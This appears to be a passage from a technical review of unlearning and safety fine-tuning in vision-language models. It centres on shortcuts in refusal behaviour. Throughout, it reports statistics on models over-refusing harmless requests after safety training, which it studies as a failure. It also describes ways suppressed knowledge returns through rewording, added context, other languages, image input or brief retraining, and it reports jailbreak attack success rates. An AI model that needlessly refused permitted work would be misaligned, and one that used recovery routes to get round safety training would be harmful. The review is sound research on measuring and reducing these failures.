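A filter that depends on particular words will misfire when those words appear in other contexts. Dang and colleagues found that putting "SARS-CoV-2" in a wrong answer option disrupts unlearned models, and they credit Thaker and colleagues with first showing such fragility in RMU. Dang and colleagues also tested DPO, trained here to prefer "I don't know" over the answers in the forget set. Accuracy on the altered questions fell by 31.8% or 58.4%, depending on the retain loss, which is more than with RMU. The unlearned models were therefore fragile whether or not the training target was a refusal.

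Their remedy adds random noise to the model's internal representations of retained examples during training. This blurs the boundary between inputs that contain a forget-set word and inputs that don't. They estimate the probability that the noise cancels the effect of such a word as

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + k)]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance caused by the word and ν is the variance of the added noise. The factor k compares how sharply the model's loss reacts to small changes with and without the word. More noise raises P, but never above one half. In practice, the noise recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 18.5% or 60.9% for NPO, but too much noise made performance worse.

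Sentence structure can also act as a trigger. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* took models that had unlearned the Challenger disaster and tested them on harmless questions with the same structure as the forgotten ones. For example, a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart has a counterpart about how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 36% of the harmless questions correctly, compared with 6% after unlearning with gradient difference and 26% after NPO.

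RMU left this score almost unchanged at 34%, but it reduced accuracy from 70% to 56% on harmless questions that shared words with the forget set. In this experiment, NPO was sensitive to both words and structure, and RMU mainly to words. JensUn++, the paper's own method, trains the model to refuse and kept both scores at their original level. Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't have to make it over-sensitive to wording, at least in this small test.

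As in *SafeEraser*, better retain data helped. The researchers built a training set that included harmless questions with the same words and structures as the forgotten ones. With this data, gradient difference kept 45.2% accuracy on retained questions, up from 23.8% with older data and close to the original 51.1%. NPO stayed at about 40% accuracy on these questions but forgot the target facts much more thoroughly. RMU's forgetting improved little, so good data may not be enough for every method.

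### Making the correlation the target

All these methods are designed to remove harmful answers or knowledge, and any change in a shortcut is a side effect. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead targets the shortcut itself. Its method, PURGE, concerns object recognition, where a VLM may report an object because the image shows that object's usual background.

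PURGE builds the forget and retain sets in three ways. The first masks the pictures so that the retain set shows only objects and the forget set only backgrounds. The second retains pictures the model answers correctly and forgets those it gets wrong. The third retains pictures that show the object without its usual background cues, and forgets the answer "yes" for pictures that show the cues without the object. Training uses gradient ascent, KL-regularised unlearning or NPO.

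The third version with NPO worked best in most tests. On Waterbirds, it raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 79.6% and left average accuracy almost unchanged at 90.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on data derived from Waterbirds reached 77.1% on the worst group, but its average accuracy was only 81.3%. Fine-tuning without unlearning therefore achieved most of the worst-group gain, though PURGE better preserved average accuracy.

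The researchers also tested full VLMs on pictures that contained the usual background cues but not the object. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.6-7B reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases, depending on how the researchers made the pictures. After unlearning, it did so in 12% to 23% of cases.

The third version's training data create a new risk, because a model could fit them perfectly by reversing the shortcut and answering "no" whenever the background cue is present and "yes" whenever it is absent. The researchers kept the other two combinations of object and cue for testing, and a model that had fully reversed the shortcut would score close to zero on those. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on its worst combination rose from 32.0% to 60.1%, so it did not fully learn the reversed rule. Its overall accuracy was 77.5%, however, so some combinations remained much harder than others.

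Across three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's answers changed from correct to incorrect after unlearning. However, the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gains. It reports the unlearned model's accuracy on MM-SpuBench, a test of spurious correlations, as 78.3% in this analysis and 71.9% elsewhere.

PURGE is hard to distinguish from supervised training because, when the only expected answers are "yes" and "no", making a wrong "yes" less likely is much the same as teaching "no". Much of its success may come from choosing examples where the background doesn't match the object, which reveal when a model is relying on the background.

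PURGE's experiments do not include refusals, but the same idea could apply to them. For a model fine-tuned on VLGuard, the forget set could hold the model's refusals of harmless requests that begin with "share" and its answers to harmful requests that begin with "what". Unlike *Safety Mirage*, this experiment would test whether unlearning can remove an existing shortcut. Labeling would be the difficult part, since people agree more easily on whether a picture contains a bird than on whether a request is harmful.

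*Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs* (Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues, 2026) targets unsafe combinations of things that are harmless separately. It represents a scene as two objects and a relation, such as a child drinking wine. Its loss weakens the unsafe combination while preserving each object, the same relation between other objects, and other relations between the same objects. These preserved cases stop the model from treating one part of a harmful example as the sign of harm, which is similar to the purpose of *SafeEraser*'s harmless pairs.

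Anilkumar and colleagues tested the method only on CLIP, using a child eating a hamburger as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture on a scale from −1 to 1. For reworded captions of the target scene, the score fell from 0.30 to −0.39, while scores for four preserved cases changed by 0.01 to 0.06. The preserved content included a happy child, a hamburger and people drinking coffee. An adult eating a hamburger would be a harder test, since it differs from the target in only one element. CLIP also does not write answers, so there is no refusal rate to measure, and the results cannot show whether the method would prevent over-refusal in a VLM.

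## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

A model that stops answering a harmful request may have lost the ability to answer it, or may still have that ability but not use it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) call these outcomes removal and suppression in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models. They discuss recent evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge behave more like suppression.

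The difference matters for shortcuts because suppression has to be selective. Let k(x) be the probability that a model would answer request x if nothing held it back, and g(x) the probability that its training makes it hold back. Then

P(answer | x) = k(x) · (1 − g(x))

Removal lowers k for a dangerous request, however a user words it. Suppression leaves k unchanged and raises g, so the model needs some feature of the request to determine when g should be high. That feature may be the request's harmfulness or, again, a shortcut such as its opening word. Real training probably changes both k and g, but researchers can look for suppression by asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

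### Three kinds of question about the same faces

Lin and colleagues tested unlearning in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with photographs of ten public figures. They tried to make the model forget three of them and still recognise the other seven. The original question began with "What's" and asked for the person's name. The reworded version was a command to identify the person. A yes-or-no question asked whether the picture showed a named person, and the name was always correct.

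The forgetting score is the share of pictures of the three people for which the model did not give the name or say yes. The retention score is the share of pictures of the other seven for which it did. Each cell in the table gives forgetting, then retention. The last column adds general background about the person, such as a profession, without the name. The HFRU method changes only the image encoder.

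| Model | Original question | Reworded | Yes or no | With background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.67%, 81.14% | 17.00%, 81.14% | 2.00%, 99.14% | 10.33%, 95.00% |
| RMU | 54.00%, 40.57% | 98.00%, 4.14% | 23.33%, 94.29% | 20.67%, 79.86% |
| NPO | 99.67%, 4.71% | 100%, 0.14% | 99.67%, 0.14% | 100%, 0% |
| HFRU | 99.67%, 99.14% | 99.67%, 99.57% | 96.00%, 99.43% | 99.67%, 99.86% |

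RMU made the model worse at naming people in general without making it forget the three targets in particular, so its 98% is misleading without the retention score. After RMU, the model named almost nobody when told to identify a person. When asked the original question, however, it named the people it should have forgotten in 46% of their pictures and the people it should have remembered in 41%.

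After RMU, the model's responses depended much more on the wording of the question than on who was in the picture. Before unlearning, the model named the retained people equally often in response to the "What's" question and the command, so RMU introduced this sensitivity to wording. The effect resembles that of the word "share" on LLaVA-1.5 after training on VLGuard, but Lin and colleagues tested only one question and one command, so they cannot tell which difference between the two was responsible.

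The yes-or-no results suggest that RMU left much of the knowledge in place, since the model still said yes to 77% of the pictures of forgotten people. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* that such questions can expose suppression because a model may learn not to produce a name while its image encoder still represents the face, and it can then confirm the name when the question supplies it. However, a model that said yes to everything would also appear to recognise everyone. Asking about the wrong person as well would show whether the model recognises the faces or just tends to say yes.

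NPO, by contrast, removed nearly everything it was supposed to remove, but the model kept less than 5% of what it was supposed to retain. The damage was mostly confined to recognising people, as the model's average on four general tests fell only from 59.92% to 54.56%. Chen and colleagues' NPO models kept much more of their ability on ordinary visual questions.

Averaging the scores hides these failures. The mean of all forgetting and retention scores across the three kinds of question is 50.52% for the original model, 50.72% for NPO and 52.39% for RMU. A model that has forgotten nothing gets almost the same average as one that has forgotten nearly everyone. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that the way researchers combine scores can change which method appears better, and that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

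### Context and further training

Giving the model background information restored much of what RMU had appeared to remove, with no change to the weights, and the forgetting score fell from 54% to 20.67%. Part of this drop reflects an easier question, since the information also helped the model name retained people and had helped the original model. But with this help the model named forgotten and retained people equally often, in about 80% of their pictures, so there was no sign of selective forgetting.

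Lin and colleagues also trained the unlearned models further and found that recovery, too, depended on wording. After training on 1% of the forget set, the RMU model's forgetting score on the original question was 22.33%, about the same as before unlearning, but its score on the reworded command stayed at 95.67%.

Training on 200 unrelated images lowered RMU's forgetting score to 29% on the original question and 22.33% on the reworded one, and raised its retention on the original question from 40.57% to 79%. Lin and colleagues conclude that unrelated data mainly harm retention and do not restore forgotten knowledge, which fits most of their results but not this one.

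With more unrelated data, forgetting scores rose again, but several models reached 100% forgetting with exactly 14.29% retention, or one in seven. A model that gave the same retained person's name for every picture would get the same scores. A high forgetting score after retraining can therefore mean that the model no longer uses faces to identify people.

These retraining tests are better for diagnosing whether knowledge remains than for simulating an attack. The answers used for retraining came from the original model, and anyone who has that model does not need to recover its knowledge from the unlearned one.

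HFRU did far better on the initial tests. It first trains the image encoder on captions that name the wrong thing, which breaks the link between a picture and its usual label. It then uses reinforcement learning to penalise the forgotten name and reward a more general description. Jia and colleagues come from the same group as Lin and colleagues, so another group should repeat the comparison. HFRU was not fully durable either. Training the unlearned model on 1% of the forget set lowered its forgetting score from 96% to 38.67% on yes-or-no questions, though only to 84.33% on the original question.

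These results all concern faces, not harmful instructions. A model can lose the link between one face and one name with little effect on its other abilities, but many harmful requests draw on general abilities that the model also needs for harmless ones. HFRU's success with faces therefore doesn't show that changing the image encoder would make a model safer, nor does RMU's failure show that Chen and colleagues' RMU models would fail in the same way.

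### Forgetting in text and the return of the image

*Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge a language model has unlearned in text can return when the full VLM receives an image. This seems to conflict with Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that text-only unlearning protected LLaVA-1.5 against image-based attacks.

In the newer study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, to label memes as hateful or not, and to label COVID-19 memes with one of three levels of harm. They grouped the memes by text similarity, chose some groups as the forget set, and tried to make the models mislabel those memes while still labeling the rest correctly.

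Their own method, also called stochastic meta-unlearning (SMU), prepares a model for text-only unlearning. It runs a few unlearning steps on the language model, puts the result back into the VLM, and measures forgetting and retention with images. It then adjusts the weights from which unlearning starts so that the same steps work better next time. For comparison, they applied NPO and RMU through the whole VLM. The table gives InternVL3-8B's accuracy on the forget set, where lower means more forgetting. Each arrow runs from accuracy on the meme's text alone to accuracy on the text with its image.

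| Method | Hateful memes | COVID-19 memes |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 39.41% → 73.30% | 35.32% → 8.92% |
| RMU | 59.99% → 77.06% | 32.34% → 10.04% |
| SMU | 5.82% → 18.20% | 4.32% → 8.43% |

Accuracy on hateful memes rose under all three methods when the image was included. Accuracy on COVID-19 memes fell sharply under NPO and RMU, but accuracy on memes the models were meant to retain also fell, from above 50% to below 30%. The fall therefore reflects general damage more than selective forgetting. The rise on hateful memes is not clear evidence of recovered knowledge, because an image may supply information that the text lacks.

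The results for Qwen2.5-VL are hard to use because one set of figures is probably mislabeled. The hateful-meme figures for NPO and RMU are identical in the main comparison and an appendix, even though the appendix describes a different experiment, in which unlearning changes the image side of the model.

SMU's very low scores suggest suppression rather than forgetting. Random guessing would label half of the hateful-meme forget set correctly, but InternVL3-8B after SMU labeled only 5.82% correctly from the text. It still labeled 72.76% of the retained memes correctly. Unless many of its outputs were unreadable, the model had learned to recognise the forget set and give the wrong label. The text within each group is similar, which gives the model an obvious cue for recognising the forget set.

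*One Modality to Forget Them All* tested unlearning on harmful requests, using the same three-part loss as Chakraborty and colleagues' study. Text-only unlearning reduced the attack success rate on FigStep's images to below 5% in LLaVA-1.5 and two other VLMs, so the protection carried over to a standard image test.

Unlearning was weaker against harmful requests in other visual forms, even though nobody had retrained the models. The safety classifier LlamaGuard-4 judged 16.3% of LLaVA-1.5's responses unsafe, while 69.2% contained no refusal phrase. The true rate of harmful answers is uncertain because some responses without a refusal were nonsense, and LlamaGuard-4 missed 74% of the unlearned models' responses that human annotators judged unsafe. The paper gives no results on these pictures before unlearning, so we cannot say how much of the original behaviour returned.

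Text-only unlearning cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on the standard test from 86% to 1% but barely changed its internal representations of harmful images. The similarity between the representations before and after unlearning was 0.95, where 1 means no change. This suggests that unlearning mainly changed the final choice between answering and refusing. The result may not apply to RMU, whose loss acts directly on internal activations.

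Whether text-only unlearning carries over to images may depend on whether the model learned the material from text or from images. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained models on facts presented as either images or written descriptions. When a model had learned from images, unlearning with descriptions mainly reduced its accuracy on descriptions and had little effect on its accuracy on images. LLaVA-1.5's willingness to answer harmful requests may come mostly from its language model, which text-only unlearning can change, whereas a model trained on memes has also learned from their pictures.

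*Words Before Pixels* (2026) found that forget sets containing text often produced stronger unlearning in VLMs than images alone. A developer could therefore use text for unlearning but would need to test the result with images.

### Durability in text-only models

In text-only models, brief retraining often reverses unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Yi-6B to forget a set of data, using gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the answers it was meant to retain. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. After one pass of training on the forget set, it returned to about 77%.

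This test is hard to pass because the retraining data included the forgotten material, so even a model that had never seen that material could have learned it. The speed of recovery is therefore more informative than recovery alone. Unrelated data also restored performance in some of Xu and colleagues' experiments, but more slowly. In one case, the forgetting appeared permanent and left other abilities intact, a combination they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

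*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a forgotten answer. Unlearning increased the influence of neurons that lower the probability more than it reduced the influence of neurons that raise it. The model seems to have learned to suppress the answer while keeping much of the original knowledge, which corresponds to g rising and k changing little in the formula above.

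In the experiment most relevant to this topic, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) tested which kind of harmless training brings back unlearned knowledge. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other facts about the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions about names.

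Training on similarly worded questions restored more of the forgotten names than training on facts about the same people. This held for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, even long training on the facts restored nothing, while training on the questions brought names back within a few updates. Suppression in these models thus depended heavily on the form of the question.

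Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the forget-set questions in varied ways before unlearning. Unlearning was faster, later training restored less of the unlearned knowledge, and the models kept more of their general ability. Nobody has tried this on VLGuard, where it would mean varying how the harmful requests in the forget set begin.

### When suppression may be enough

A developer who wants a model to withhold harmful answers may not need to remove the underlying knowledge, because users who can only send requests cannot exploit knowledge that returns only after retraining. Xu and colleagues' comparison gives this argument some support, since only retraining reliably restored the unlearned knowledge. Worked examples, lower numerical precision and prompts designed to recover the knowledge all failed on models whose general performance had collapsed. However, a developer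 could not use a collapsed model, and Lin and colleagues' results show that context can be enough to recover knowledge from a model that still works.

The argument fails when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain it. This hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5, because the original model is public too. *DETER* (2026) suggests suppressing a subject during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. This made knowledge of the subject harder to regain than filtering the training data or unlearning afterwards did.

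A developer can undo the suppression by accident even if the weights are private. Companies update their models and sometimes let customers fine-tune them. Fine-tuning on 200 unrelated images was enough to reverse much of RMU's effect on face recognition. A developer who relies on suppression would need to repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

Suppression also has to hold for every kind of request users can send. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used one unlearning method to make Llama 3 forget invented facts in English, then asked for those facts in other languages. The model passed their test of forgetting in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in Devanagari. The size of this gap may differ for other methods or real facts, but a user could find it without access to the weights.

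An unlearned model also has to keep answering harmless requests. Dang and colleagues frame their tests around ordinary users, who reach a model through an interface and don't intend to attack it. They found that a word from the forget set can disrupt answers to harmless questions, so suppression can fail these users even if it stops every attacker.

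## Other ways to break the correlation

Chen and colleagues trained their supervised and unlearned models on the same skewed requests. A developer could instead change the requests so that the opening word no longer predicts the right response, or keep the requests and change the replies the model learns to give. A third option, steering, needs no further training.

### Balancing the opening words

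In the invented dataset of 2,000 queries, a rule that answers queries beginning with "what" and refuses all others is right 85% of the time. Someone could reword every query so that it appears once beginning with "what" and once with another opening, without changing its meaning or the right response.

| | Opens with "what" | Opens with another word |
|---|---|---|
| Safe queries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
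| Unsafe queries | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The same rule is now right for 2,000 of 4,000 queries, or 50%, which is no better than refusing everything. The lowest loss a model can reach from the first word alone rises from 0.418 to ln 2, or 0.693, so learning the word no longer lowers the loss. In the simple model of training described earlier, the initial pull on the first-word weight drops from 0.35 to zero, and it stays at zero during training. The pull on the harm weight still starts at 0.5s, so the model learns harm first even if harm is hard to see.

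An easier method is to discard queries until all four groups are the same size. The smallest group has 100 queries, so this would leave only 400 of the original 2,000. Giving the rare queries more weight keeps all the data, but in the simulations by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, large models still did badly on rare groups.

Balancing removes only the cues that someone has found. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) partly automates the search for cues in judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. It lists the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label, then uses a language model to slightly edit examples containing them so that the correct label changes. Each phrase then appears with conflicting labels and predicts neither. For VLGuard, the equivalent would be to write harmless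 requests that begin with "share".

Rewriting can also create a new cue. If a language model rewrote only the harmful requests, its style would mark them as harmful. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a similar problem in models that score answers, where an edit meant to change an answer's quality may also change irrelevant features. To fix this, the paper pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie, which teaches the scoring model not to reward features such as bullet points for their own sake.

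No published study appears to have balanced the opening words in a VLM's safety data and then tested the model with reworded questions. This would not be hard, since Chen and colleagues already reword requests to begin with "what" and "share" for their tests.

### Pairing each question with two pictures

A model can still ignore the picture when the wording is balanced. Suppose the 2,000 queries are instead 1,000 questions, each asked once about a picture that makes it harmless and once about a picture that makes it harmful. A rule based only on the text gives the same response both times, so it is right 50% of the time. Examples like these, which differ only in what determines the right response, are called counterfactual pairs. The Prompt Decouple loss in *SafeEraser* uses such data and cut failures on harmless picture-question pairs from 100% to about 30%.

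A rule based only on the picture could still be right every time. To prevent this, each picture must also appear with both a harmless and a harmful question. VLGuard does this for its safe pictures, but it pairs its harmful pictures only with refusals, and it does not systematically repeat questions with different pictures.

Making the image pairs is laborious. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar et al., 2025) started from unsafe photographs and used GPT-4o to describe a small edit that would make each one safe. An image editor made four attempts at a time, and GPT-4o checked the results with about five yes-or-no questions about what should and shouldn't have changed. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers then rejected 23% of the rest by hand, which left roughly one edit in five. The final set has 1,510 pairs.

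Helbling and colleagues used the method to train simple safety classifiers on top of existing image encoders, with 2 to 32 examples of each class. Adding the edited pictures improved the classifiers' performance on unseen pictures. Every added picture was both edited and safe, so a classifier could have learned to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety, but that would not explain the improvement because the test pictures came from the original dataset. The experiment did not involve refusals or a model that writes text.

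Balanced data can remove the reward for ignoring the picture, but the model also needs an image encoder that can distinguish the two pictures in a pair. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, represents them more similarly than it represents the closest safe and unsafe pictures in the original dataset. LLaVA-1.5 made more errors on the pairs whose representations were most alike.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) fine-tunes three VLMs for safety on preferred and rejected answers together with pairs of contrasting pictures, and measures over-refusal on MOSSBench. It mainly compares these models with models trained on four related datasets. The *ContraSafe-VL* models differ from the others in their training objective as well as in their use of paired pictures, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of the pairs.

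### Harmless examples in each form

The clearest controlled test of a related idea in VLM safety training varies the form of the requested answer, not the opening word. Shayegani and colleagues found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when asked for a location in a picture instead of a text answer. They then fine-tuned only the language model of Qwen3-VL-8B to close this gap.

The training set had 120 refusals, 100 of them in response to location requests. It also had 1,400 harmless requests on related subjects and 1,548 ordinary location tasks. For the harmless requests, the researchers used the original model's answers as targets, after removing refusals and mistakes.

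Refusals of harmful location requests rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on VLSU, a set of harmless pictures with harmful questions. On Asimov-2.0, a set of robot-safety scenarios that the training did not cover, they rose from 4.9% to 68.9%. Refusals of harmful text requests also rose on both sets. The model's accuracy at locating ordinary objects barely changed (65.5% to 65.4%).

Shayegani and colleagues then retrained the model without parts of this data. The table shows how often the model refused harmful location requests from VLSU, harmless location requests about people, and harmless requests for text from MOSSBench.

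| Training data | Harmful, location | Harmless, location | Harmless, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 9.7% | 0.3% | 15.3% |
| Full set | 96.5% | 1.3% | 24.7% |
| No harmless requests on related subjects | 99.8% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| Safety data for location requests only | 94.2% | 2.3% | 55.0% |
| Safety data for text requests only | 1.8% | 0.0% | 27.3% |

Without the related harmless requests, the model refused nearly everything, even though the ordinary location tasks remained in the training data. When all the safety data concerned locations, the model learned to refuse harmful location requests and still answered harmless ones, but it refused more than half of MOSSBench's harmless requests for text. The harmless examples had not prevented this because none of them asked for text. If opening words work the same way, a developer would need harmless examples with each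 opening that appears in the harmful requests.

The full set still raised refusals of MOSSBench's harmless requests by 9.4 points. Refusals of their harmful counterparts rose by a similar amount, from 73.8% to 85.2%, which looks more like a general increase in refusals than a better ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A second model, VisionReasoner-7B, improved more clearly. After training, its refusals rose from 48.0% to 80.3% on the harmful counterparts and from 2.3% to 13.0% on the harmless requests.

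Instructing a model to refuse dangerous requests was a poor substitute for fine-tuning. A system message with this instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests to 27.7%, more than fine-tuning did. It raised the average refusal rate for harmful location requests only from 9.9% to 20.4%, compared with 86.1% after fine-tuning.

### Replies that reason about the picture

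Another approach keeps the harmful requests but replaces the stock refusals. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested how training on VLGuard's refusals affects a model. They gave harmless instructions from MSSBench to a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned on VLGuard. The model refused 17.62% of the instructions when given as text alone, 32.57% when paired with their own pictures and 42.15% when paired with a plain white picture.

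This resembles the blank-image effect in released models, but here the training data are known. Every VLGuard example includes an image, and about two-thirds of the replies are refusals, so the model could have learned to associate images in general with refusing. Ding and colleagues do not report the same three refusal rates before training, so it is unclear how much of the difference VLGuard caused.

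A larger VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, then rewrote VLGuard's 2,000 refusals. Each new reply explains why the request is unsafe and then responds safely. The requests stayed the same, so their opening words were still skewed.

They also built a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), in which each request refers to two pictures. Language models wrote harmful requests involving two objects, replaced the objects' names with references to the pictures, and softened the wording. An image generator drew the objects. Human experts and GPT-4o then sorted the results. The training set got 4,000 requests whose text still showed harmful intent, and the main test set got 2,185 neutrally worded ones. For training, InternVL2.5-78B wrote replies that describe both pictures, reason about the danger of combining them and then respond safely. The researchers added 500 ordinary questions and called the training method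 MIRage.

After this training, InternVL2.5-8B's attack success rate fell from 80.12% to 0.24% on the easier test requests, where a picture shows something dangerous, and from 84.51% to 0.20% on the harder ones, where neither picture does. Its average accuracy on five general tests rose from 60.47% to 61.30%. But every MIS test request is harmful, so a model that always gave a warning would also score almost perfectly.

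MSSBench is a better test of judgement because it pairs each question with both a safe and an unsafe situation. The table shows how often InternVL2.5-8B responded correctly in each, and the average of the two. A model that always helps or always refuses would average about 50%.

| Training | Safe situations | Unsafe situations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.67% | 3.00% | 51.3% |
| VLGuard | 63.33% | 60.33% | 61.8% |
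| VLGuard with reasoned replies | 88.33% | 35.44% | 61.9% |
| MIRage | 87.67% | 40.00% | 63.8% |
| MIRage, text only | 99.00% | 14.67% | 56.8% |
| MIRage, replies opening with "I'm sorry" | 43.67% | 72.67% | 58.2% |

The reasoned replies to VLGuard's requests prevented most needless refusals, but the model also missed more unsafe situations, and its average hardly changed. The new replies seem to have made the model less likely to refuse without making it better at distinguishing safe situations from unsafe ones. MIRage's average is only two points higher, which is weak support for Ding and colleagues' view that MIRage improves safety mainly through better visual reasoning.

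The last row isolates the effect of the stock apology. GPT-4o rewrote the MIRage replies to begin with "I'm sorry", and accuracy in safe situations fell from 87.67% to 43.67%. The requests and pictures were the same, so the change in the replies must have caused the drop. Kim and Kim found a similar effect in text-only models.

Ding and colleagues report a GPT-judged average on MOSSBench that appears to be the refusal rate. It rose from 5.67% to 20.33% with MIRage and to 87.33% with VLGuard. The VLGuard result is close to the 95% that Rong and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

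VLGuard's replies lack the written reasoning that a reasoning model normally produces, which could explain that 95%. To test this, Ding and colleagues added written reasoning before VLGuard's original replies and fine-tuned another reasoning model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, on the result. Its accuracy on one general test still fell from 69.80% to 49.07%. With the rewritten replies it fell only to 66.53%, so the refusals themselves caused much of the drop, at least in this model.

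Ding and colleagues did not change the opening words of their test questions. The word "share" might still trigger warnings from a model trained on reasoned replies.

### Steering along a refusal direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, start from the finding that language models represent refusal partly as a direction in activation space. They compute this refusal direction, d, by averaging the activations for harmful text requests that the model refuses, subtracting the average for ordinary requests that it answers, and scaling the result to length 1.

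They first tried moving each input's activations h further along d in proportion to how far they already pointed that way. This made models refuse harmless pictures too, because activations for pictures tended to point towards refusal whatever the picture showed. Their solution was to measure the average activation m for plain images in random colours and subtract it. The full method, called MARS, acts at one chosen layer and amounts to

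h → h + r·d if (h − m)·d > 0, and no change otherwise

Here r is the distance from h − m to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text requests and one for answered ones. The size of the push does not depend on how strongly the input points towards refusal, so a harmless request just past the threshold gets a full push.

The researchers asked five VLMs to describe 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. The table shows refusal rates with and without steering, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures.

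| Model | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

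Subtracting the average for coloured images was essential for some models. Without this step, steering made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of the safe pictures and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9%. This supports one possible explanation for the blank-image effect, that pictures produce signals resembling those of unsafe content. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the same models almost never refused safe pictures before steering.

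Harmless requests may be refused more often than the table suggests. D'Incà and colleagues measured refusals of ordinary safe pictures, not of harmless pictures that look dangerous, like those in MOSSBench. They also counted every refusal to describe an unsafe picture as a success, though a description with a warning might serve the user better.

The refusal direction may itself contain a shortcut, because the harmful and ordinary requests that define it come from two separate datasets, MaliciousInstruct and Alpaca, which may also differ in phrasing. Wang and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on activations from separate sources easily learns sentence form instead of harm. D'Incà and colleagues chose the layer partly by checking the direction against harmful requests from a third dataset, but they did not vary the wording of a request while keeping its meaning.

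### Comparing the approaches

The approaches address different cues, so a developer could combine several of them.

| Approach | What it needs | Cue it addresses | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced openings | Rewordings of every request | Opening word | Not measured in VLMs |
| Paired pictures | Edited or generated pictures, with checks | Question text alone | Most edits fail |
| Harmless examples in each form | The model's own answers, filtered | Form of answer requested | 9.4 points more refusals on MOSSBench |
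| Reasoned replies | A larger VLM to write them | Stock apology | About 15 points more refusals on MOSSBench |
| Steering | Access to activations, text requests, coloured images | Presence of a picture | 0.5 to 9.8 points more safe pictures refused; lower accuracy in one model |
| Unlearning | A forget set and a retain set | Link between opening word and refusal | Irrelevant replies; 1 to 2 points of accuracy |

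The methods cannot be ranked by these side effects. The two MOSSBench increases come from different judges and different models, which refused 5.67% and 15.3% of the harmless requests before training. The steering figures come from a picture-description task, and Chen and colleagues did not test their unlearned LLaVA-1.5 models on MOSSBench.

The safety gains are also hard to compare. The attack success rates of near zero on MIS and about 10% on reworded VLGuard requests come from tests that measure different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Of the approaches with published results in VLMs, only unlearning has been tested by changing the opening word, so it is unknown how much the others would weaken that shortcut.
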